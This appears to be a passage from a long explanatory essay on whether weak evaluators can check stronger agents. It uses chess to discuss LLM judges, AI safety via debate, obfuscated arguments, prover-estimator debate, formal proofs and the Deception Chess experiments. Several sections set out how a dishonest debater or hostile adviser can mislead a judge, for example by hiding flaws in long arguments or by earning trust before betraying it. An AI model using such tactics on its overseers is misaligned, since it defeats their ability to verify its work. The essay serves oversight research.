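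Guid's formula would have kept these models in the right order because it assumes independent mistakes. Here the judge makes every mistake the models make, so it counts each improvement on its own answers as an error. The problem is slightly less severe in chess because a position offers many wrong moves. If the players chose different wrong moves from the judge's, both players would score 80 and the judge could not tell them apart.

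Experts can correct the judge's bias by grading a small random sample of the same answers. Dorner and colleagues analyse a method called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form calculates

corrected score = judge's average on many answers + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade) on a few answers

Suppose the judge passes 70 percent of 100,000 answers. Experts then grade 400 others and pass 78 percent, while the judge passes 71 percent of the same 400. The correction is 7 points, which raises the estimate from 70 to 77 percent. This method gives the right result on average, however biased the judge is. But the correction has sampling error because it comes from only 400 answers, and having the judge grade more answers does not reduce that error.

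How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its grades and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with the judge than it would with 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many expert grades and no judge. Their main theorem shows that if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives a good answer, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most two. For example, 1,000 expert grades and a judge no more accurate than the model are at most as useful as 2,000 expert grades alone.

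In a case close to the limit, a model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones. The judge catches all 100 bad answers but also rejects 100 good ones, so it is right 90 percent of the time, as often as the model. Only half of its rejections are correct. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each expert grade is worth 1.8 expert grades used without the judge. When a model rarely fails, a judge that errs as often as the model misses the few failures or mixes them with false alarms.

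The theorem rests on several conditions:

- Each answer is either good or bad. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- The experts' sample is random, and the method is unbiased.
- The method uses only the grades, without modelling which questions are hard for the judge.
- The judge is no more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

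A high rate of agreement with experts does not overcome the limit. In the example, a judge that ignored the answers and rejected one in ten at random would agree with the experts on 82 percent of them. It would also report the correct average, 90 percent, but would save no expert work. High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of models either. If a judge agrees with experts 85 percent of the time for every model, it can overrate or underrate each model by up to 15 points, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 30 points.

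In practice, the savings were smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the savings factor stayed below two in almost every case. With right-or-wrong grades, the only exceptions came when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem does not depend on which models are current. Dorner and colleagues add that the theorem also applies to human judges, such as crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they grade.

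*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false approval into the estimate, with assumed limits on how bad those rates can be. The theorem's methods do not have this information, so this approach could do better than a factor of two, but only to the extent that the assumed limits are right. Setting those limits requires knowing how often the judge errs on the particular model being evaluated, which may be the hardest thing to find out for a new model.

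*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) addresses a different task, picking the best few items from a list by comparing them in pairs. It reports that correcting a cheap judge's bias costs less than paying for a leading model, if the user can accept missing some of the best items. The leading model found all of them for about 42 cents, and the saving will vary as prices change. This result doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, whose theorem is about estimating a model's average score.

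### One costly decision

An average can hide the decisions that matter most. Suppose one agent loses 0.10 units on each of 10,000 decisions. Another loses 100 units on each of five decisions and 0.05 on each of the rest. Both have a mean loss of about 0.10, but five decisions account for half of the second agent's total loss. Guid and Bratko made the same point about chess, where one bad move can lose an otherwise excellent game.

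Large losses also make the average unstable. Regan and colleagues suggest limiting the penalty for any one move, or removing each player's worst errors one at a time to see whether the ranking changes. That makes sense for comparing chess players, but a cap hides the size of the worst losses, which an evaluator worried about a disaster needs to know.

The evaluator may never see a disastrous decision. If one in every 10,000 of an agent's decisions is disastrous, an evaluator who examines 2,200 at random has about an 80 percent chance of finding none. Even if the sample includes one, a weak evaluator may grade it as good, and it will then count in the agent's favour when the grades are averaged.

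A track record does help in judging a single decision, because it supplies the error rate for Bayes' rule. In Crafty's analysis, 1.1 percent of Capablanca's moves and 5.4 percent of Steinitz's were blunders, meaning errors of more than one pawn. The evaluator from the earlier example rejects 80 percent of errors and 10 percent of good moves. If it rejects a move, the chance that the move is a blunder is about 8 percent for Capablanca and 31 percent for Steinitz.

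But these rates come from Crafty, which would have counted Kasparov's bishop move against Short as a blunder too. They are also averages over ordinary positions, and an agent may err far more often in unusual ones, as KataGo did with rings. Kasparov's record made it likely that his bishop move was good, but someone had to analyze the position to establish that it won.

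## Is checking a decision easier than finding it?

An evaluator who analyses a proposed chess move doesn't have to repeat the search that produced it. How much work this saves depends on what the agent claims about the move and on who helps check it. A forced mate, in which one side can give checkmate whatever the other side does, is the simplest case because the rules determine whether the final position is checkmate.

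### A mate in three

Suppose a chess engine playing White reports a mate in three. The sequence has five plies (single moves by one side), three by White and two by Black, and ends in checkmate. For simplicity, suppose also that the side to move always has 30 legal moves.

A club player with no help would have to go through every sequence of five moves. There are 30^5, or about 24 million, and going through them at ten seconds each would take nearly eight years without a break.

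A written proof removes most of this work. It needs only one move for White at each turn, because one winning move is enough, but it must cover all 30 possible replies each of the two times Black moves. That leaves 30 × 30 = 900 lines, which the player could check in two and a half hours. The player needs to know the rules and work carefully, but doesn't need to be good at finding mates.

A second strong player can reduce the club player's work to checking a single line of play. One expert plays White's moves, the other picks the best defence for Black each time, and the club player checks whether the final position is checkmate. The reduction in work grows quickly as the mate gets longer.

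| Forced mate in | Lines in a full search | Lines in a written proof | Lines in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | 24 million | 900 | 1 (5 plies) |
| 5 moves | 20 trillion | 810,000 | 1 (9 plies) |
| 10 moves | about 10^28 | 20 trillion | 1 (19 plies) |

However, the dispute requires more trust than the written proof does, because the verdict now depends on the experts' skill instead of the club player's. One line proves nothing about the other 899. It is good evidence only because Black's expert wanted to escape and would have chosen a better defence if there was one. If that expert overlooks the only defence, the club player accepts a false claim, which is a miss. If White's expert goes wrong in a position where the mate exists, the club player rejects a true claim, which is a false alarm.

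A claim can also take less work to prove than its denial. Proving that White has no mate in three requires a defence against every move White could try at each of three turns. If White has 30 possible moves per turn, that takes 30^3 = 27,000 lines.

### What a limited checker can verify

Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem or checking a solution grows with the problem's size. A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check that quickly, even if finding the proof takes far longer. For example, a completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution. A long chess mate in which Black has only one legal reply at every turn is similar, because the whole proof is one sequence of moves.

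PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs. Searching for an ordinary forced mate is one of them, because the program can examine the lines one at a time and remember little more than the current one. The written proof, however, becomes 30 times longer with each extra move. Most computer scientists believe that these three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. So even the idea that some solutions are fundamentally easier to check than to find is a conjecture.

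A checker can go beyond written proofs by asking questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes the standard arrangement, in which a trusted verifier with little computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover. An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can very probably convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE.

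Much of the verifier's power comes from asking random questions. Suppose a prover claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In Rūsiņš Freivalds's test, the verifier instead picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and checks whether A(B*r*) equals C*r*, which takes about three million multiplications. A wrong C passes this test with probability at most 1/2, so it passes five independent tests with probability at most 1/32.

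Random questions are much less useful for checking the mate. If only one of the 900 lines fails, a randomly chosen line has a 1 in 900 chance of exposing the error. Shamir's method avoids the problem by rewriting the claim as algebra, so that a single false step affects most of the questions the verifier might ask.

That rewriting requires an exact mathematical description of the task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem fails if the task involves consulting a black box, which gives answers without showing how it reaches them. Human judgement is one example. They show that a limited verifier can still check such tasks if two provers compete, as the two chess experts do.

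### The debate theorem

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum debate game. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

In their example, two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's preference may change after every statement, much as a chess program's evaluation can change with each extra move it searches. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to continue until one agent concedes that it can say nothing more to change the judge's mind.

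Their theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge program for which optimal play in a debate of reasonable length gives the right answer. The proof uses the fact that every PSPACE problem can be written as a claim about a game: there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on, until a simple test decides the winner. The chess claim "White can force mate" has this form. If the claim is true, the agent defending it can always choose a move that keeps it true, so the opponent has no winning reply.

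A debate can also settle a long calculation. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, which is one too many. She must say how many there are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. After about 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some addition and test whether that number is prime.

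The theorem assumes that both agents play optimally with unlimited computing power and that the judge settles the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues treat the central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as a hypothesis to test with human judges. They worry that people may keep a false belief whatever the opposing agent says. A conclusion may also depend on many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows only one line of argument.

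The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels identified the digit 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, two agents saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the honest agent won 88.9 percent of the time. The dishonest agent had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, the honest agent won only 74.4 percent of the time. Similarly, a chess player who claims that White has a forced mate should name White's first move at the outset, so that the claim can't shift when it is challenged.

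The two debaters in the digit experiment had about the same ability, but equally strong agents may share a weakness. If two copies of KataGo had debated whether its ring-shaped group was safe, both would probably have missed the danger, so the judge would have heard no objection.

### Why a quiet move has no short proof

If the engine's rook sacrifice leads to a quick mate, the club player can check it by having the two experts dispute it. But the engine might instead move a knight to a slightly better square, which it evaluates as a 0.3-pawn improvement for White, with no forced line to follow. After five plies, the experts have reached another quiet position that the club player can't judge either, so the theorem's assumption that the judge can check the last step fails.

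The experts could play on until the rules decide the result. Irving and colleagues recommend this for Go, where even a novice can see which side has the higher score at the end. But a quiet move in an even chess position may not change the result of perfect play. If the position is a draw with or without the knight move, the move's only advantage is that fallible opponents lose more often after it.

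One game can't reveal such an advantage. Suppose the move raises White's expected score from 0.50 to 0.53, and half of all games are drawn. The experts would have to play about 1,100 games with the move and 1,100 with an alternative for that difference to equal two standard errors. To show that the move is the best, they would also have to compare it with the other 28 alternatives.

Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent that admits ignorance and defends the admission. If Alice says that nobody can win a game within 100 moves, Bob can refute her by doing so. For the knight move, the honest outcome would often be that neither side can prove its case. Games are also a favourable setting for debate, because few real problems are two-player contests, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges.

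### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports a more serious difficulty from experiments in which human debaters argued about physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a practical amount of time. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range, almost every range the judge examines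 will contain no factor.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge for long, but they found a general method that worked for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater argues for a relevant subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong, then repeats the step with other subclaims. If ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about one in a thousand, so the debater almost certainly has a useful false premise without knowing which one it is.

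A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. In Barnes and Christiano's honest examples, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a single step. If an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 37 percent chance of being right.

The debaters in the 2018 theorem have unlimited computing power, so they would find the flaw. For debaters with limited power, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have enough computing power to verify. Similarly, in chess, Black's expert might be sure from long experience that a claimed mate in ten fails, but be unable to find the defence.

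Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) restores the guarantee for some problems. The honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements needed stays fixed however long the argument is. To check a legal contract written by an AI system, a person might have to read only a few sentences.

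In return, the debater must be able to write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge. In the mate example, White's expert writes out all 900 lines, Black's expert points to a bad one, and the club player checks only that line. The club player reads less, but White's expert still has to write every line, and a mate in ten would need 20 trillion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument that people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning was short.

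In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep the argument short by changing the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. The debate then continues with that subclaim.

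Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, his error shrinks to 0.01, so she gains very little from hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

The method also penalises some honest arguments, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

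Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If a randomly chosen quarter of them were always wrong, each would have a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the claim would always fail, so ρ is 4. In the mate proof, one unanswered reply out of 30 is enough to make the claim false, so ρ is 30 at each of Black's turns. The reward that an honest Alice can count on after *d* levels of division is 1/ρ^(d+1). With two levels, that is 1/64 for ρ = 4 and 1/27,000 for ρ = 30.

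The protocol therefore suits conclusions supported by many separate pieces of evidence, but it rejects true claims whose only proofs are fragile. Each extra subclaim also multiplies Bob's work by roughly eight, so Alice can divide her claim into only a few parts at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues now say the method mitigates the obfuscated argument problem. Their July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

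### When a person does the checking

These theorems treat the judge's answers as correct, but people also make mistakes when they carry out a simple check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when a person who questions a language model can accept its claim. The claim must be definitely true or false and must stay fixed during the review. They also require that:

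- each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers;
- the person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability *c*;
- an honest model answers each question adequately with at least a known probability *a*;
- the person has time for enough checks.

Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The chance that it passes *n* checks in a row is then at most

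[1 − c(1 − q)]^n

and a true claim passes them all with probability at least (*ac*)^*n*. More checks make it harder for a false claim to survive, but they also give the person and the model more opportunities to spoil a true one.

Zhang and colleagues apply this to a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements. For each check, the organiser picks a requirement at random and checks it correctly with probability 0.9. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, *q* is 0.99, and the organiser needs 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting it below 5 percent. With that many checks, the minimum chance of acceptance that the formula guarantees for a correct schedule is below one in a trillion, even if the model always answers adequately. Checking the whole list twice would be better, because it takes only 200 checks and, if the organiser's errors are independent, misses the broken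 requirement only 1 percent of the time.

Small checks work much better for Freivalds' matrix test, because each one has at least a 50 percent chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues compared five such tests with one direct multiplication that took the same total effort. They wanted at most a 5 percent risk of accepting a false claim and at least a 90 percent chance of accepting a true one.

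| Method | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The direct method is exact, but a person is more likely to make a mistake with it, so only the random tests meet both targets. This comparison assumes error rates that nobody has measured in people. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw just one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

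### Is evaluation easier in general?

Alignment researchers disagree about how often a decision is easier to check than to find, as a mate in chess is. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano have argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, so people can supervise AI systems on work they could not do themselves. John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky deny that people can rely on this, especially when a system produces plans or research that people don't know how to judge.

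Tasks with a visible result support Leike and Christiano's view that checking a decision is easier than finding it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a person who couldn't program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it has done one. Zhang and colleagues add some psychological support, citing work by Mercier and Sperber which suggests that people tend to be better at evaluating other people's arguments than their own.

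The opposing side can point to tasks where the result doesn't show how good the decisions behind it were. Irving and colleagues give an example themselves: an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game. Similarly, anyone can write a short program that is sure to stop, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. A programmer can choose a design that is easy to understand, while an evaluator has to deal with whatever design the agent chose.

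Much of the disagreement seems to come from comparing different kinds of claim. An agent can show that a solution exists by producing one for the evaluator to test. But showing that a plan has no serious hidden fault requires considering everything that could go wrong, just as proving that White has no mate requires covering all of White's attempts. People who want useful work from an AI system need the first kind of claim, and people who worry about harm also need the second.

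Checking can also be much easier than finding but still impossible in practice. Reading the proof of a mate in ten takes less than a hundred-trillionth of the work of a full search, but no person could read its 20 trillion lines. Barnes and Christiano similarly believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough for debate to verify. This puts Christiano closer to his critics than the general slogan suggests, although he and Barnes hoped other methods could handle such decisions.

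### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics is the clearest case in which a weak evaluator can verify the work of a much stronger agent. In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program can check them all. The checker for Lean, a widely used language for writing such proofs, applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a reader who could neither find nor follow the proof can still learn whether it is valid. An obfuscated argument does not get past such a checker, because the program examines every step instead of following one line of dispute.

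Research on debate shows why machine-checked proofs are useful. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had one of their main 2023 theorems formalised in Lean. Human readers had to check the faulty theorem in the preprint on prover-estimator debate, and three of the paper's six authors eventually found and fixed the error.

OpenAI tested the approach on a much larger scale on October 6, 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in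 theoretical computer science, and that mathematicians had not confirmed the results on famous problems.

About 42 percent of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI plans to add more. A result without one isn't necessarily wrong, but specialists have to check it, and they need far longer than a computer does.

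Within a day, on October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs and others to clarify statements or assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, and that a company representative said it had published about half the results without full verification. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because one day was far too short for mathematicians to examine the rest.

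Writing a formal proof also takes work, even if checking it is quick. In September, OpenAI made a separate claim about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Mint also reports that mathematicians question whether AI proofs are clear enough for others to understand and build on.

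A valid proof doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. A computer could confirm every theorem in the collection, but it couldn't determine whether OpenAI's claim is true or whether a theorem is new or important.

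The checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If someone copies a chess position with a bishop on the wrong square, a correct proof of mate in three will be about a different position. Similar mistakes are easy to make in Lean, where subtracting 3 from 2 as natural numbers gives 0 because natural numbers can't be negative. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore change its meaning. A valid proof also establishes nothing useful if its assumptions contradict one another. Someone who understands the subject therefore still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

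## Do advice and explanations from a stronger agent help?

A computer can check a formal proof without understanding it, but most chess moves come with no proof. If a chess engine sacrificed its rook and explained why, a club player would have to judge the explanation as well as the move. This would be hard even if the engine were designed to help the player win, and harder if the engine might be working against the player.

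### When to stop listening

Miller and colleagues proposed their friendly and hostile chess advisers partly to find out when a weaker player should listen to advice. They call the advisers oracles because an adviser can only send messages, such as a suggested move or several moves with reasons. The player knows the probability that the adviser is friendly. The researchers would set this probability low enough that always ignoring the adviser works better than always obeying it, so advice would help only a player who can tell good advice from bad.

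The researchers most want to measure how low the chance that an adviser is friendly can fall before the player stops listening. They write that a player who ignores any adviser with less than a 40 percent chance of being friendly would be worse news than one who keeps listening down to 20 percent.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the player scores 0.50 on average without help. A player who obeys every suggestion scores 0.99 with a friendly adviser and 0.01 with a hostile one. If *p* is the probability that the adviser is friendly, obeying pays when

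0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) > 0.50

which means that *p* must be above 50 percent. Now suppose the player checks each suggestion and rejects those that look bad. This throws away some of the friendly adviser's best moves but avoids some traps, so the scores become 0.80 and 0.40. Listening then pays whenever *p* is above 25 percent. The better the player can sort advice, the lower the threshold.

To check whether the player takes the advice into account, Miller and colleagues would have the player choose a move before seeing any advice, then either keep that move or switch to a suggested one. They would also watch for nearly lost positions, where even a player who distrusts the adviser has little to lose by following the advice.

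The hostile adviser risks revealing that it is hostile each time it suggests a move that looks good but fails later, because the player may see the flaw in time or the opponent may fail to exploit it. It can build trust with good moves first, but too many of them may leave the player in a position they can win without further help.

The best move a friendly adviser can suggest may look so odd that the player rejects it. Suppose the best move would raise the player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, but the player would accept it only 20 percent of the time. A plainer move would raise that chance by 5 points, and the player would accept it 80 percent of the time. If a rejected suggestion changes nothing, suggesting the best move adds an average of 2 points, and suggesting the plainer one adds 4. A friendly adviser may therefore help more by suggesting a weaker move that the player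 is more likely to accept.

Whether a friendly adviser can prove its loyalty depends on how much harm an adviser could still do once trusted. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a player must open two of many doors, and an adviser who knows what is behind them suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize and the rest nothing. A friendly adviser suggests the door with the great prize first, but a hostile one won't do this, because afterwards it could only make the player miss the small prize. Finding the great prize behind the first door therefore shows that the adviser is friendly.

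Suppose the game also has a trap that springs only if the player opens its door second, and that the trap does more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile adviser would then lead the player to the great prize first in order to be trusted about the second door, so no first suggestion can prove that an adviser is loyal. Nor can a long record of good suggestions, if one later decision could undo all the good they did.

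### Deception Chess

In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong tried something similar with people as the advisers. In the first game, described in *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), a weak player received advice from three stronger players in a group chat. One adviser was honest and the other two were trying to make the player lose. The opponent was a chess program chosen to be stronger than the player and weaker than the advisers. A second game followed with different people.

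| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | Up to roughly 1500–1600 | Roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, estimated at 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Time used | 2.5 of 3 hours | A little over 2 of 3 hours |
| Result | Win | Loss |

Alex won but misidentified the honest adviser. He put a 70 percent chance on it being Aphyer, who was one of the liars. He had concentrated on judging the moves instead of testing the advisers, avoided positions that seemed risky, and trusted a move more when all three advisers agreed on it. He found choosing among their suggestions much easier than finding a move himself.

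Alex was also lucky, because one of Aphyer's lies may have saved the game. At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a queen move. Aphyer privately thought it was the best move too, but invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex believed this and played something else. Engine analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped. Aphyer had planned to be almost entirely honest at first and betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the chance never came.

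The game also illustrated the friendly adviser's problem. At move 30, Zane suggested a pawn move that led to a simple winning ending. Everyone else found it suspicious, and Alex chose another move. Zane wondered afterwards whether it would have been better to avoid suggesting suspicious-looking moves, even correct ones.

In the second game, one of the liars urged Max to capture a rook. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but time was short and Max took the rook. White captured his queen on the next move, and Max lost the game. He said afterwards that he was sure the adviser who had urged the capture was lying, and he was right. Max could not follow lines more than a move or two deep, so the advisers had argued mostly from general principles, which the liars could do as easily as the honest adviser.

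One win in two games is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. Alex's win is a little more informative than this range suggests, because by the Elo formula a player rated 850 would expect to score only about 0.09 against an opponent rated 1250. The advice therefore probably helped him, even though some of it came from liars. A beginner would probably have lost the second game without any advice.

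Zane called the first result "a positive update" but doubted it would hold with a larger gap in skill. Readers disagreed more about the second game, in which Max misread chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers meant. Some thought this spoiled the test. One reader replied that people who rely on AI advice will be similarly confused, and that preventing such confusion is part of an honest adviser's job. Another answered that someone who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even with three honest advisers.

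Zane organised only two games. A game with three honest advisers would have shown how much of the loss came from confusion and how much from deception. Another reader suggested using an opponent weaker than the player, so that a loss would be strong evidence that the dishonest advisers had done harm.

### Questioning the advisers

A whole game takes hours and yields one result, so Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, asked readers to judge single positions. In each position, two advisers recommended different moves, and Willis wrote the arguments for both.

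In the first position, readers with self-reported ratings of about 1450, 1900 and 2100, on different scales, all chose the deceptive adviser's move. The strongest called the honest adviser's objection to that move "total nonsense", but Willis said the objection was his sincere view. The choice was difficult because the two moves were close in strength, but an honest adviser can evidently fail to persuade readers just by arguing badly.

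In the second position, the reader rated about 1450 could ask questions. The honest adviser recommended moving a pawn one square, and the deceptive adviser recommended moving it two. The reader asked both about several variations and pretended that he would ignore their advice and play his own move. He then chose the deceptive adviser's move with 75 percent confidence.

| Move | Engine's value for the player, in pawns |
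|---|---|
| Honest adviser's move | +2 |
| The reader's own two ideas | 0 |
| Deceptive adviser's move | −2 |

On these values, following one of the advisers beats ignoring both only if the player picks the honest one more than half the time.

The reader had mostly asked about replies he had already thought of. The refutation was a pawn capture that the deceptive adviser had dismissed in its opening statement, and the reader never asked the honest adviser about it. In a debate of the kind Irving and colleagues proposed, the honest side would have raised it, but Willis's advisers responded only to the reader, not to each other. Hearing about the capture might not have been enough, because the reader still could not see why Black was winning after following Stockfish's analysis for 12 plies.

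### Teaching grandmasters

Even when a much stronger program gives honest help, people may not be able to learn from it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four grandmasters new ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. One grandmaster was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800.

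The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's neural network that distinguished its strong lines of play from weaker ones. They kept a pattern only if another program could learn it from examples and it contained something missing from human games. They illustrated each pattern, or concept, with a set of chess positions.

The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main lines of calculation. Finally, they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts, without help. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

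| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. If all the answers were independent, that difference would be a little over two standard errors.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the king's position, which later made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster praised the idea after seeing it. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

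However, all four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's analysis, so there is no untaught group to compare them with. Their scores may have improved because the new puzzles were easier or because they had grown used to this kind of puzzle. The scores also measure how well they predicted AlphaZero's moves, which is the same as finding good moves only when AlphaZero is right. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

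### Explanations that apply to new positions

AlphaZero's lines showed the grandmasters what to play, and they had to work out the underlying idea themselves. Most players would prefer to have the idea explained in words, but an explanation can be true of a position and still be unrelated to why the move is good.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* introduces a test of whether a motif explains why one move is better than another. A motif is a property that a position either has or lacks, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". A motif that explains the difference should usually be present in positions that follow the better move and absent from those that follow the worse one. It should also usually be absent when the player makes the better move but loses the advantage a few moves later. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups of positions.

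In one position, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups. But the pawn was still on d6 after the player had lost the advantage, so its presence could not have made the move good.

Leading language models did badly on this test when the researchers simply asked them for motifs. Across 100 positions from master games, Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 6.2 percent. The researchers then used a method called BinProp, in which a model proposes motifs one at a time and a program counts how often each occurs in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. BinProp keeps a motif if it is more common in the winning positions and does not largely repeat an earlier one. To explain a move, it picks motifs that are useful in general and fit the positions that follow that move. This raised Fable 5's average to 29.6 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's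 to 20.5 percent.

The material motif appeared in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and only 5.5 percent of the losing ones. It is an excellent general guide, but it would count against the rook sacrifice. The club player already knows that being a rook down is usually bad and needs to know why this position might be an exception.

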